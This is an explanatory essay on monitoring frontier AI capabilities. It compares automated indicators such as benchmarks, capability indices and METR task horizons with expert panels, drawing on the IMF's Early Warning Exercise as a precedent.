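# Combining automated warning indicators with expert panels to monitor frontier AI capabilities

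## Capability jumps, tail risks and two kinds of evidence

Capability monitoring means tracking what the most advanced AI models (frontier models) can do, so that developers and governments can prepare before a new ability causes harm. Testers routinely run each new model through benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of tasks, and compare the results with those of earlier models. Experts judge what the scores mean and what the tests may have left out. Some warning systems outside AI formally combine measurement with expert judgement, as the International Monetary Fund does in its early warning exercises on the world economy.

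The main reason to monitor capabilities is tail risk, meaning outcomes that are unlikely but very harmful. A common example is a novice building a biological weapon with a model's help. Several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models could meaningfully help such a novice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review on which more than 100 experts advised. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" behind such decisions. Models improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly, so governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait.

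### What counts as a jump

A capability jump is a gain in what frontier models can do that is clearly larger than the earlier trend predicts for that period. Models improve all the time, so a gain alone is not evidence of a jump.

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a capability index, a single score for each model that it estimates statistically from results on many benchmarks. In June 2024 the leading model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stood at 130.0. Twelve weeks later OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. It scored 136.6. By Epoch AI's figures the best non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year, which comes to 1.4 points in twelve weeks. The actual gain was 6.6, and even the bottom of o1-mini's 90% uncertainty range, 133.0, lies above what the trend allowed. Since then the frontier has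 advanced by 14 points a year, so a gain of 6.6 points over six months would now be ordinary. (The calculation benefits from hindsight. A monitor at work in September 2024 would have had fewer models to fit a line through and a shakier baseline.)

### Forecasting, detecting and judging

A monitor may have to forecast a capability jump, detect one that is under way, or judge whether it matters. A method can do well at one of these tasks and be useless for another.

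*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) shows the difference between forecasting a capability and detecting it. Howe trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting values and recorded when each one acquired induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. An internal component that attends to the preceding word forms before induction does. The time at which it formed ranked the 30 runs almost perfectly by when induction would arrive (a rank correlation of 0.977), with a median notice of 975 training steps, about 15% of the run. A rule based on the training loss, the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, ranked the runs equally well. The two rules would therefore look equally useful from the correlations alone, but the loss rule's median notice was only 50 steps. Howe calls it a "nowcast" because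 it picks up the change as it happens.

Judging whether a jump matters is a different task, because a rise in a benchmark score doesn't imply a proportional rise in harm. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's previous leading model for such work had scored 78.5%. OpenAI also decided that Astra had reached the level its safety framework labels Critical for cybersecurity. It pointed to the model's ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws, which a test built on known flaws does not measure. A critical threshold is a capability level at which a developer or regulator has said stronger safeguards are needed. Monitors often set a lower alert threshold so that the warning comes first. Anthropic had to make the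 same kind of judgment earlier in 2026 about a jump by its model Claude Mythos Preview.

### Why jumps are hard to foresee

Developers can predict the overall effect of more training fairly well because performance improves along a smooth curve as computing power grows. Bengio and colleagues note that this pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. Particular skills may not follow the curve. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues gave the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes models as highly predictable in general, although nobody can determine in advance which abilities will appear or when.

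Bengio and colleagues give the addition of large numbers as an example. Models improved at it sharply once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually as the models grew. Because the gain came from a change in prompting, a monitor that tested each model once, at release and with the old prompts, could have missed it.

Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such gains are, and Bengio and colleagues take no side. They write that researchers cannot yet determine whether new prediction methods will make emergence easier to forecast.

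Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), whom they cite, argue that many apparent leaps come from the choice of metric. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the case, all-or-nothing scores such as exact match show sharp jumps, while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly and predictably with scale. For example, suppose an answer consists of ten tokens (words or pieces of words), the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the test gives credit only for a perfect answer. The score is then *p*¹⁰, so as *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. Tracking *p* would have shown the improvement before the score rose sharply.

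This is good advice about which quantity to track, but it solves less of the problem than it seems to. Many of the things people worry about are all-or-nothing, like the test. An attacker who gets nine steps right in a ten-step attack on a computer system gains nothing. The usable ability can therefore arrive quickly even where the underlying skill grows slowly. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024), whom Bengio and colleagues also cite, try to predict scores on individual benchmarks from proxies for the loss. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) points out that their method still treats each benchmark as an independent trajectory. The method also can't make predictions about a skill that has no benchmark.

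Newer evidence indicates that some jumps are not artefacts of scoring. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined Pythia, a family of small public language models, at five sizes, with ten training runs for each size. On a task that required the model to continue a repeated sequence, the probability it gave to the right token stayed very small and then jumped between one saved version of the model and the next. The timing varied at random from run to run, but larger models learned the task earlier on average. All ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, while some runs of the smaller models never learned the task. The jumps appeared in the probability of the right token, which is the kind of fine-grained measure that the metric argument recommends. The two findings can both be true, because Schaeffer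 and colleagues compared models of different sizes, while Baherwani and colleagues followed single runs through training on single test items.

Howe's result is the most hopeful one for forecasting, but the warning signals failed in some tests. In an artificial language where the early component was useful for other reasons, the simple warning signal gave a false alarm in all 10 runs in which Howe had made induction impossible. A rule that combined two signals avoided these errors. In separate experiments, a warning rule that Howe had tuned to give few false alarms on ordinary training runs no longer gave advance warning when the training method changed. That is a serious limitation for frontier monitoring, because the clearest jump in Epoch AI's index came with a new way of training and using models. Howe's method also requires access to a model's internals during training and a known precursor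 for each ability, and the experiments covered only small models.

Human forecasters have a poor record too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reviews a contest that the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021. Professional forecasters expected the best model to reach 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022. The result was 50.3%. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, up from the previous 5% after four years of almost no progress. The forecasting record is not uniformly bad. In the follow-up contest, the results on two benchmarks fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's own forecasts, close to the middle, although the other forecasters' predictions were again too low.

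It is safer for a monitor of frontier models to depend on fast detection than on forecasting, though a correct forecast still helps.

### Flags, false alarms and misses

An indicator is a measured quantity, such as a benchmark score, that a monitor tracks over time because it may signal a capability jump. A screen combines one or more indicators with a fixed rule that turns them into a yes or a no. A panel is a group of experts who give judgements by a set procedure. A screen or a panel can raise a flag, which is a recorded signal that a model or trend needs attention.

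Every reporting period then ends in one of four ways.

| | A jump occurs | No jump occurs |
|---|---|---|
| **Flag** | Correct warning | False alarm |
| **No flag** | Miss | Correct silence |

A false alarm takes up reviewers' time, may delay a release, and makes people slower to react to the next flag. A miss means a new ability arrives before anyone has prepared for it. With a given set of indicators, a stricter rule for raising a flag generally leads to fewer false alarms but more misses.

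The table leaves out time, and a correct warning may still come too late to use. Lead time is the interval between a warning and the event it warns of. For a forecast, that event is the jump itself, while for a monitor that detects jumps after they have begun, it is a later event, such as the model's public release or its reaching a critical threshold. Howe's scoring rule gives no credit for a warning that comes after the event.

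### What a screen does well, and what a panel does well

An automated screen is fast, and anyone with the same data and rule can check its result. It also measures change against a fixed baseline, which people find difficult because they get used to progress. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Transformer, October 2025), by the Safety Report team, observed that abilities which would have seemed startling a year earlier had become footnotes in product updates.

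A screen can detect changes only in what it measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of progress for a speed-up. Three of them, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, showed strong evidence of one: they jumped once when reasoning models arrived, then rose two to three times as fast as before. The fourth, an index based on a coding test in which models get five attempts and no outside tools, showed none. That may be because developers had not trained models for those conditions, or because the index had only about a year of earlier data, too little to reveal a break. Either way, a monitor using only the fourth measure would not have flagged a speed-up.

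An average across tasks can be as misleading as a badly chosen test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In a breakdown by type of task, the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing a certain kind of infrastructure code. Tests can also become saturated, which means that models score so high that the test no longer registers improvement. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so an even better successor would get the same score.

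A panel can consider evidence that has no past scores to compare it with, such as a surprising result from one experiment or news of a changed training method. The closest parallel in current practice is red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues write that a key advantage of red-teaming over benchmarks is that a red team can adapt its tests to the system it is testing. They also report doubts about whether red-teaming results are reproducible, since the findings depend on who is on the team and what instructions they get. A panel's judgments probably depend on its members and instructions in a similar way.

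Expert probabilities vary with the choice of expert. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues describe, participants estimated the chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, while superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%. The specialists' estimate would have triggered a rule that called for action at 10%, but the superforecasters' estimate would not.

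Panels are also slow to convene and open to pressure. Bengio and colleagues note that a company delaying a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, and experts the company employs or pays will know this. Outsiders have trouble checking a panel's conclusions. According to the website Globaia, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed research acceleration at Anthropic in November 2026 and concluded that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

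### A running example

A hypothetical example makes the trade-offs easier to calculate. A monitor publishes a report every quarter, with or without a flag, and each quarter has a 5% chance of a capability jump, independent of earlier quarters. The 5% is chosen for easy arithmetic. The real rate is unknown, and Epoch AI's index has shown only one clear break since 2023, which is too few to estimate it from.

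If the chance of a jump is 5% a quarter, the chance of at least one within a year is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Over five years it is 64%, so there is more than a one-in-three chance that the monitor runs for five years without a jump occurring. On average, 100 quarters would include about 5 with a jump and 95 without. A monitor that never raised a flag would be right in those 95 quarters but miss every jump, while one that raised a flag every quarter would catch every jump but give 95 false alarms.

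## The IMF's early warning exercises as a precedent

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) runs probably the most developed system for combining statistical models with expert judgement about tail risks. In its Early Warning Exercise, the IMF looks for such risks to the world economy twice a year. The G20 group of large economies requested the exercise in 2008, according to the IMF's *Early Warning Exercise (EWE)* (2023). The IMF conducts it with the Financial Stability Board, which represents central banks and financial supervisors, and held a first trial run in spring 2009.

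The IMF failed to highlight the weaknesses that led to the financial crisis of 2007–08. According to *The IMF Response to the Global Crisis* (Robinson, 2014), a background paper for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, the IMF's vulnerability exercise at the time covered only emerging markets, because staff implicitly assumed that advanced economies had little risk of a crisis. Departments also worked in isolation, and staff tended towards groupthink.

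### Vulnerabilities and triggers

The exercise does not try to predict when a crisis will come. *Anticipating the Next Crisis* (Ghosh, Ostry and Tamirisa, 2009) argues that nearly every crisis combines an underlying vulnerability with a specific trigger. In Thailand in 1997, companies owed large debts abroad and finance companies had lent heavily against property. Falling asset prices and worsening terms of trade then triggered the crisis. In the United States in 2007, the vulnerability was a boom in credit and house prices under weak regulation, and the trigger was the collapse of the subprime mortgage market. Analysts can look for the vulnerability beforehand, but nobody can reliably forecast the date because almost any event can be a trigger.

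The exercise concentrates on the links between risks, an approach IMF staff call "connecting the dots", because finding a vulnerability isn't enough. Ghosh and colleagues note that many commentators saw US house prices rising fast before 2007, but fewer understood how lightly regulated, heavily indebted investment firms could turn a fairly minor mortgage problem into a global crisis. Statistical models help staff search systematically and discipline their judgement, but each crisis differs from the last, so staff also need consultation and educated guesses. In its design paper, the IMF (2010) likewise chose a mixture of methods over a single crisis model. *Forewarned Is Forearmed* (Lipsky, 2010) gives the practical aims as earlier corrective action and better contingency planning.

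### From a list of topics to a closed meeting

The work begins with quantitative models of each country's vulnerabilities. IMF staff add what they hear from market participants and on visits to large financial centres, and the IMF's chief economist hosts a conference call with leading academics. An Early Warning Group, with members from several departments, draws up possible topics from this material. IMF management appoints a senior staff member to chair the group, which consults the First Deputy Managing Director, the IMF's second-in-command, before the final choice of topics. People therefore use their judgement well before the presentation, when they decide which model results deserve ministers' attention.

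The draft goes to management and department heads but skips the IMF's standard review. *IMF Multilateral Financial Surveillance* (Zettelmeyer, 2018), a background paper for the evaluation office, credits skipping this review with preserving the intellectual curiosity behind the exercise. The group often makes important choices late, partly to keep the material current.

The IMF's First Deputy Managing Director presents the findings to finance ministers and central bank governors at the spring and annual meetings, about a week after staff brief the Executive Board orally. Each of the 24 constituencies that represent the member countries may send two people, but Robinson counts about 80 in the room, including staff, observers and guests. Only designated lead speakers see documents in advance, and nobody takes formal minutes. The Financial Stability Board gives a separate presentation, mainly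 on financial regulation.

The secrecy is meant to make people speak freely, but it only partly works. Officials told Robinson that some participants were still uncomfortable discussing risks and could be defensive. Most thought the warnings mattered less than the chance to hear how their counterparts in other countries viewed them.

### Model ratings and desk ratings

The IMF's vulnerability exercises, which feed into the Early Warning Exercise, are the closest parallel to an automated screen with expert review. They rate individual countries, using different methods for advanced, emerging and low-income economies.

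In the version that Robinson describes, the emerging-market model checked 28 economic and financial variables against thresholds, which staff had set to minimise the combined percentages of missed crises and false alarms. For example, a country scored 1 if its current account deficit, broadly the gap between what it pays abroad and what it earns there, exceeded 2.5% of GDP, and 0 otherwise. The model gave more weight to variables that had better separated crises from calm periods. It combined the weighted scores into four sector indices and then into an overall rating.

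Advanced economies had too few past crises for this approach, so staff instead ran a suite of models that raised red, orange or green flags, and used judgement to weight the results. A country counted as highly vulnerable if its number of flags was at least one standard deviation above the average. Robinson points out that this makes the rating relative. If every advanced economy gained the same number of flags in one year, no country's rating would change. A capability screen that compared AI developers only with one another would likewise miss a jump that they all made together.

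After the model has rated a country, the country desk (the staff who follow that country) gives its own rating. Staff discuss relevant differences between the two. The desk's rating overrides the model's, but the final note to management includes both. Advanced economies came under this procedure only in mid-2013. Before that, their ratings came entirely from models.

In the summer 2013 round, the desks' ratings matched the model's for two thirds of 145 countries. Half of the remaining desk ratings were higher than the model's and half were lower.

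The even split is evidence against the suspicion that desks use their discretion mainly to play down risks, but the totals could also balance if desks were too harsh on some countries and too lenient on politically sensitive ones. The agreement is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because desks don't reach their ratings independently of the model. *Assessing Country Risk* (Ahuja, Syed and Wiseman, 2017) describes the model result as the first step and the country team's judgement as the second. The figures also measure only how often desks overrode the models, so they can't be used to judge how often the desks were right to do so, as Robinson wrote before there was enough data to assess the system's track record.

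Country desks also have a reason to be cautious, because they have to maintain relationships with national authorities. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Multilateral Surveillance* (2019) finds that the staff behind the IMF's public report on financial stability are less open to pressure because they don't have to maintain those relationships. An evaluator who depends on an AI developer for early access to its models is in a similar position to a country desk.

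### The Tail Risk Group

The Early Warning Exercise covers risks close to the tail but leaves out most of the extreme ones, because its organisers doubt that discussing them would be useful. To fill part of this gap, the IMF introduced a separate exercise in spring 2013, run by a Tail Risk Group. Its members came from several departments, ranked below division chief and were not involved in the regular risk work. They were asked to think outside the usual assumptions and double-check the official list of global risks. Twice a year the group reported to the committee that coordinates the IMF's risk work, and then to management. Ahuja and colleagues still listed it as part of the system in 2017.

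The design addresses two sources of groupthink. People who did not write the official list have no stake in defending it, and junior staff meeting among themselves don't have to contradict a superior in the room. But the group could only advise, and its independence did not make it selective. In February 2013 it listed 19 potential tail risks, including the danger from an end to loose US monetary policy. A decision-maker who received that list would have had little reason to single out this risk, which soon became important.

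### The warning of April 2013

The Early Warning Group had considered the same danger. Since the financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve had kept interest rates low and bought bonds on a large scale, and money had flowed into emerging markets. IMF staff disagreed about what would happen when this policy ended. Most standard macroeconomic models predicted that a tightening in response to stronger US growth would, on balance, help other countries. Other staff feared a disorderly reaction in financial markets.

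The disagreement also showed in what the IMF told its members in April 2013. In the *World Economic Outlook*, its main public forecast, it expected any increase in the risk premium on emerging-market debt to be limited and temporary. In the closed session of the Early Warning Exercise, it told ministers to prepare for volatility, analysed a scenario in which US long-term interest rates rose sharply, and recommended specific measures. On 22 May, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke's testimony to Congress set off what became known as the "taper tantrum". Yields on emerging-market bonds rose significantly more than standard models had predicted.

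The expert exercise gave the better warning here, though only about a month ahead. Zettelmeyer notes that the presentation treated the danger as medium-term. Robinson calls the warning "rather late in the day" and thinks poor communication probably weakened it. One good call is weak evidence that experts generally outperform models, but it illustrates how a mixed system can lose a useful warning when it publishes the model-based view and keeps the dissenting one confidential.

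### What the 2014 evaluation found

Participants generally praised the Early Warning Exercise, but Robinson found little sign that it changed policy. IMF staff tended to treat each session as a one-off and made little attempt to follow up. Very few national officials could name a direct effect. In one case, a central bank governor had asked staff to look into a risk discussed at the meeting, and in another, a finance minister had used an idea from it in a speech. Many senior officials didn't know what their ministers had heard at the sessions.

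Until 2012, the IMF and the Financial Stability Board also agreed on a written Early Warning List, which the Executive Board received before its briefing. They dropped it partly because it took a lot of work and often had little to do with the final presentations. Those reasons are understandable, but a dated list also helps people check later which warnings came true. There are no formal minutes, so less of a record remains without the list.

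Many governments regarded the IMF's models as a "black box" and gave less weight to advice based on them. The quantity of material made this worse, because the IMF's risk work had grown to nine exercises run by five departments, more than policymakers or the IMF's own staff could absorb.

Pressure towards groupthink also remained after the reforms. In a 2013 survey, fewer than 20% of staff in the grades that produce most of the analysis agreed that employees could challenge traditional ways of doing things, compared with 58% of the most senior staff surveyed. Several senior staff told Robinson that the results didn't match their experience, since junior colleagues seemed to speak up freely in meetings. The chair of an expert panel could easily make the same mistake of assuming that junior members feel free to disagree.

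### What has changed since

By 2018 the exercise had a longer list of successes. Zettelmeyer found that it had warned of a slowdown in China in October 2013, six months before the *World Economic Outlook* began to do so, and of rising protectionism in the United States in April 2015. The IMF's public financial stability report did worse, discussing only one of six near-crises between 2013 and 2017 in any depth beforehand. The exercise's hit rate can't be calculated from its successes alone, because that requires a count of all its warnings, including those about events that never happened.

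Counting would be difficult in any case. A warning about an unlikely event is not wrong just because the event doesn't happen, and the warning may have helped to prevent it. For warnings that name both a vulnerability and a trigger, Zettelmeyer suggests waiting for the trigger and then checking whether the predicted damage follows. In 2015–16 emerging markets suffered a sudden stop (an abrupt halt in foreign capital inflows) comparable in scale to that of 2008–09. Several economies went into recession, but there was no wave of debt crises of the kind the financial stability report had led readers to fear. Zettelmeyer still considered the warning reasonable. The same check could work for AI. If a panel warned that a model would become dangerous once it had better tools, monitors could test the claim when those tools arrived.

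Other weaknesses persisted. *Strengthening the Early Warning Exercise* (Momani, Brooks and colleagues, 2013) argued that the IMF and the Financial Stability Board were not getting the full benefit of working together. In 2019, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that the two still prepared their presentations largely in parallel, and that less than a third of member countries had direct access to the presentations. From 2016, the IMF's topics also shifted towards politics, technology and declining trust. Audiences liked these subjects, but Zettelmeyer questioned whether financial tail risks were still getting enough confidential discussion. The IMF now states that it follows up on the exercise's findings through its regular monitoring of countries and regions.

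*How to Assess Country Risk* (Wiseman, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) presents a new generation of models for the IMF's vulnerability exercise. The models apply the same crisis definitions across countries and cover four areas: external finance, government finance, banking, and output and growth. The paper compares older statistical methods with machine learning, mainly through backtests, which apply a warning rule to past data as if the later years had not happened. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, performed best or close to best in three of the four areas. The IMF's older threshold method performed best for sudden stops in capital inflows that led to large falls in growth.

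The team also responded to the complaint that its models are a "black box" by letting country teams see Shapley values alongside each rating. These values divide a risk score among the variables that produced it. For one type of currency crisis in emerging markets, the team chose the second-best model because its procedure for calculating Shapley values did not work on the best one. That choice is sensible if experts have to decide whether to override the score, since they can't challenge it properly without knowing how it was produced.

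Country teams' judgement remained central to the final ratings. In a related framework for government debt, the IMF promised in 2021 to be more open about where it uses judgement.

### Limits of the comparison

The IMF can learn from crises in many countries. Ahuja and colleagues' sudden-stop model drew on 56 episodes in 49 countries between 1993 and 2015. Wiseman and colleagues used a broader definition and a longer period, which gave them 183 sudden stops, and their data on government finance covered 188 economies with an average of about two crises each since 1980. But frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, and Epoch AI's capability index has shown one clear break since 2023. At the 5% chance per quarter assumed in the running example, a monitor would wait an average of 280 years to observe 56 capability jumps.

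Even the financial sample is smaller than it looks, because crises cluster. Wiseman and colleagues warn that backtesting their banking model on the years after 2000 may test it on only one event, the global financial crisis, so they also tested it by leaving out blocks of years from other periods. AI developers compete closely and adopt each other's methods, so several of their models may improve suddenly for the same reason, and those improvements would be closer to one observation than to several.

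A monitor of frontier AI can borrow IMF procedures that need no long history, such as recording the model's rating beside the experts' or asking a group outside the regular work for a second list of risks. It can't borrow the IMF's thresholds and weights, and it has too few cases to estimate its own in the same way. More data would not remove the hardest problem. Wiseman and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on past crises cannot predict one that involves a new kind of shock or spreads in a new way.

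The IMF's timetable is also too slow for monitoring frontier AI. Financial vulnerabilities such as credit booms can build up over several years, so a twice-yearly exercise has more than one chance to detect them. At the recent pace, frontier AI capabilities would advance about as much between two meetings as they did in the September 2024 jump.

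## Choosing indicators and computing the automated screen

There is no long record of past jumps in frontier AI capabilities to learn from, so people monitoring them have to choose indicators by reasoning about which abilities would come before a dangerous one.

### Working backwards from the outcome

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a method for identifying early warning signs, which it calls canaries after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. Starting from a chosen event, such as software manipulating voters cheaply and effectively, experts list the milestones that lead to it. They then draw a graph in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. The canaries are the milestones with many outgoing arrows and any bottleneck on the only route to an important later milestone.

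The quality of the list depends on asking people about things they know. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking machine learning researchers what goes wrong with the methods they use every day, and turning each limitation into a milestone, rather than asking them for the milestones on the way to human-level AI. In the voter example, people who run online campaigns might report that targets stop chatting once they notice they are talking to a bot. Language specialists would then map the skills a more convincing bot needs.

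Cremer and Whittlestone also tried the method on human-level AI, using interviews with 25 experts from several disciplines. They drew the graph themselves, so it illustrates the method without testing it. The graph gave three candidate canaries: representations that separate the elements of an input so that a model can recombine them, flexible memory, and the use of concepts that can't be seen in a scene, such as number or intention. None of these has a ready-made score, so a monitor would have to build a test for each one. The graphs also go out of date quickly. Chatbots now hold fluent conversations, so the bottleneck in the voter example has largely gone.

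The method depends on some delay between a canary and the development it warns of, and Cremer and Whittlestone accept that progress could sometimes be too fast for anyone to prepare. They also warn that a good map of milestones could serve as a research plan and speed up the progress it was meant to track. Because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm, they suggest a low bar for what counts as a canary. But each extra indicator adds its own false alarms. If a monitor follows ten independent indicators and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a quarter, the chance of at least one false alarm that quarter is about 40%.

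Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published *Precursory Capabilities* in 2025. The paper defines these capabilities as skills a model must have to carry out a particular harmful action. It arranges them on a gradient from basic skills to the "red lines" of unacceptable risk, and calls for developers to share each one with government AI institutes as soon as they find it.

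Testing for a skill needed to cause a harm is most informative when the model lacks the skill, because the model then can't cause the harm. If the model has the skill, monitors learn less, since other obstacles may remain. Lacking the skill doesn't rule out the harm if the model didn't need it, for instance because a human accomplice could supply it.

AI developers already use a version of this idea. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body, describes "bottleneck assessments", which test for abilities that experts think would remove an obstacle to severe harm. For example, if novices can't make a biological weapon because they lack laboratory skill, testers check whether a model can guide them through laboratory procedures. Developers can often skip this test for a model that scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one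 already judged safe. A monitor can save effort in the same way, by using quick indicators for every model and demanding tests only for those that come close to a threshold.

### The main families of indicator

Most of the available indicators belong to one of five families.

| Indicator | What it can lead | What it lags | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on one benchmark | Wide use of the skill it tests | The change in training that produced the gain | Reaches its ceiling, or leaves out the skill that matters |
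| Capability index | Effects of a broad improvement | A new model's release, until enough scores exist | Averages away a jump in one narrow skill |
| Length of task completed | Use of AI for long projects | A new model's release, usually by weeks | Runs out of tasks that are long enough |
| Compute and spending | The release of a larger model | Better methods, which may not register at all | Companies stop publishing the figures |
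| Signs that AI speeds up AI research | Faster progress in later models | Adoption of AI tools inside a company | Measures activity instead of progress |

Computing power, or compute, gives the earliest notice, because a company has to buy chips and run them for months before it has a model. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better methods would raise the capability of leading models by about 0.3 units a year on its index even if training compute did not increase. The total gain was about 0.55 units a year, so a monitor that watched only compute would miss roughly half of ordinary progress. The 0.3 figure is uncertain, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Data on compute are also disappearing. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of a 2026 model release, tried to check whether Anthropic's compute was above trend and found no reliable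 estimates for recent models.

Signs that AI is speeding up AI research could warn of a lasting acceleration, since faster research now should lead to better models later. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the second figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

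Estimating the rate of research from such figures requires strong assumptions. METR researcher Kwa (2026) used standard economic models to infer from the eightfold rise in code that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

Direct tests of research skill can also give very different results. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. METR set a similar problem, but started from code that volunteers had already improved many times. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the two best of six models gained only about 1% and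 1.5%. The starting point probably explains much of the difference, because code that nobody has optimised is easier to speed up. A monitor that used only one of these tests would see a huge jump with Anthropic's but very little with METR's.

METR used the second test to calculate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent produce the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is the better value. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300.

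Spending on AI agents is easier to track. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Spending shows how much researchers value the agents but doesn't measure how much research the agents complete. OpenAI wants governments to require AI companies to publish such indicators.

Outsiders currently depend on what companies release. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions. The central conclusion, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that progress is roughly twice as fast as before, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?*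 (2026) reports that AI's growing role in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration. An automated screen can't use redacted evidence, so this family of indicators is better suited to a panel with access to that evidence.

### The length of task a model can complete

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the model can work alone. The experts METR times know little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new contractor could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could.

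METR runs each model several times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *P* to 80% gives an 80% horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). If *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6, roughly the curve for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes. With a β of 1, it would be three hours. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in reliability.

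The horizon has grown quickly. Anthropic's account gives about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November 2026, METR published results from a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A screen should therefore treat growth by a factor of about 1.8 per quarter as normal. In January, Cotra had forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the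 year, with only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

Models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

### How far the horizon depends on modelling choices

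A March note by METR (2026) shows how uncertain the estimates had become under the previous set of about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Until 3 March, METR's calculation included a term that made the fitted curves too shallow, and removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In the note, METR also tries other reasonable choices on Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time.

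| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The 9-hour result is surprising because counting failures as successes lowered the model's 50% horizon. The curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fit shallower. A shallower curve falls more slowly and crosses 50% at a longer task. Counting those failures as successes makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task, while the 80% horizon almost doubles.

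Task lengths are uncertain too. METR finds that 80% of timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, METR estimates its length, and 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

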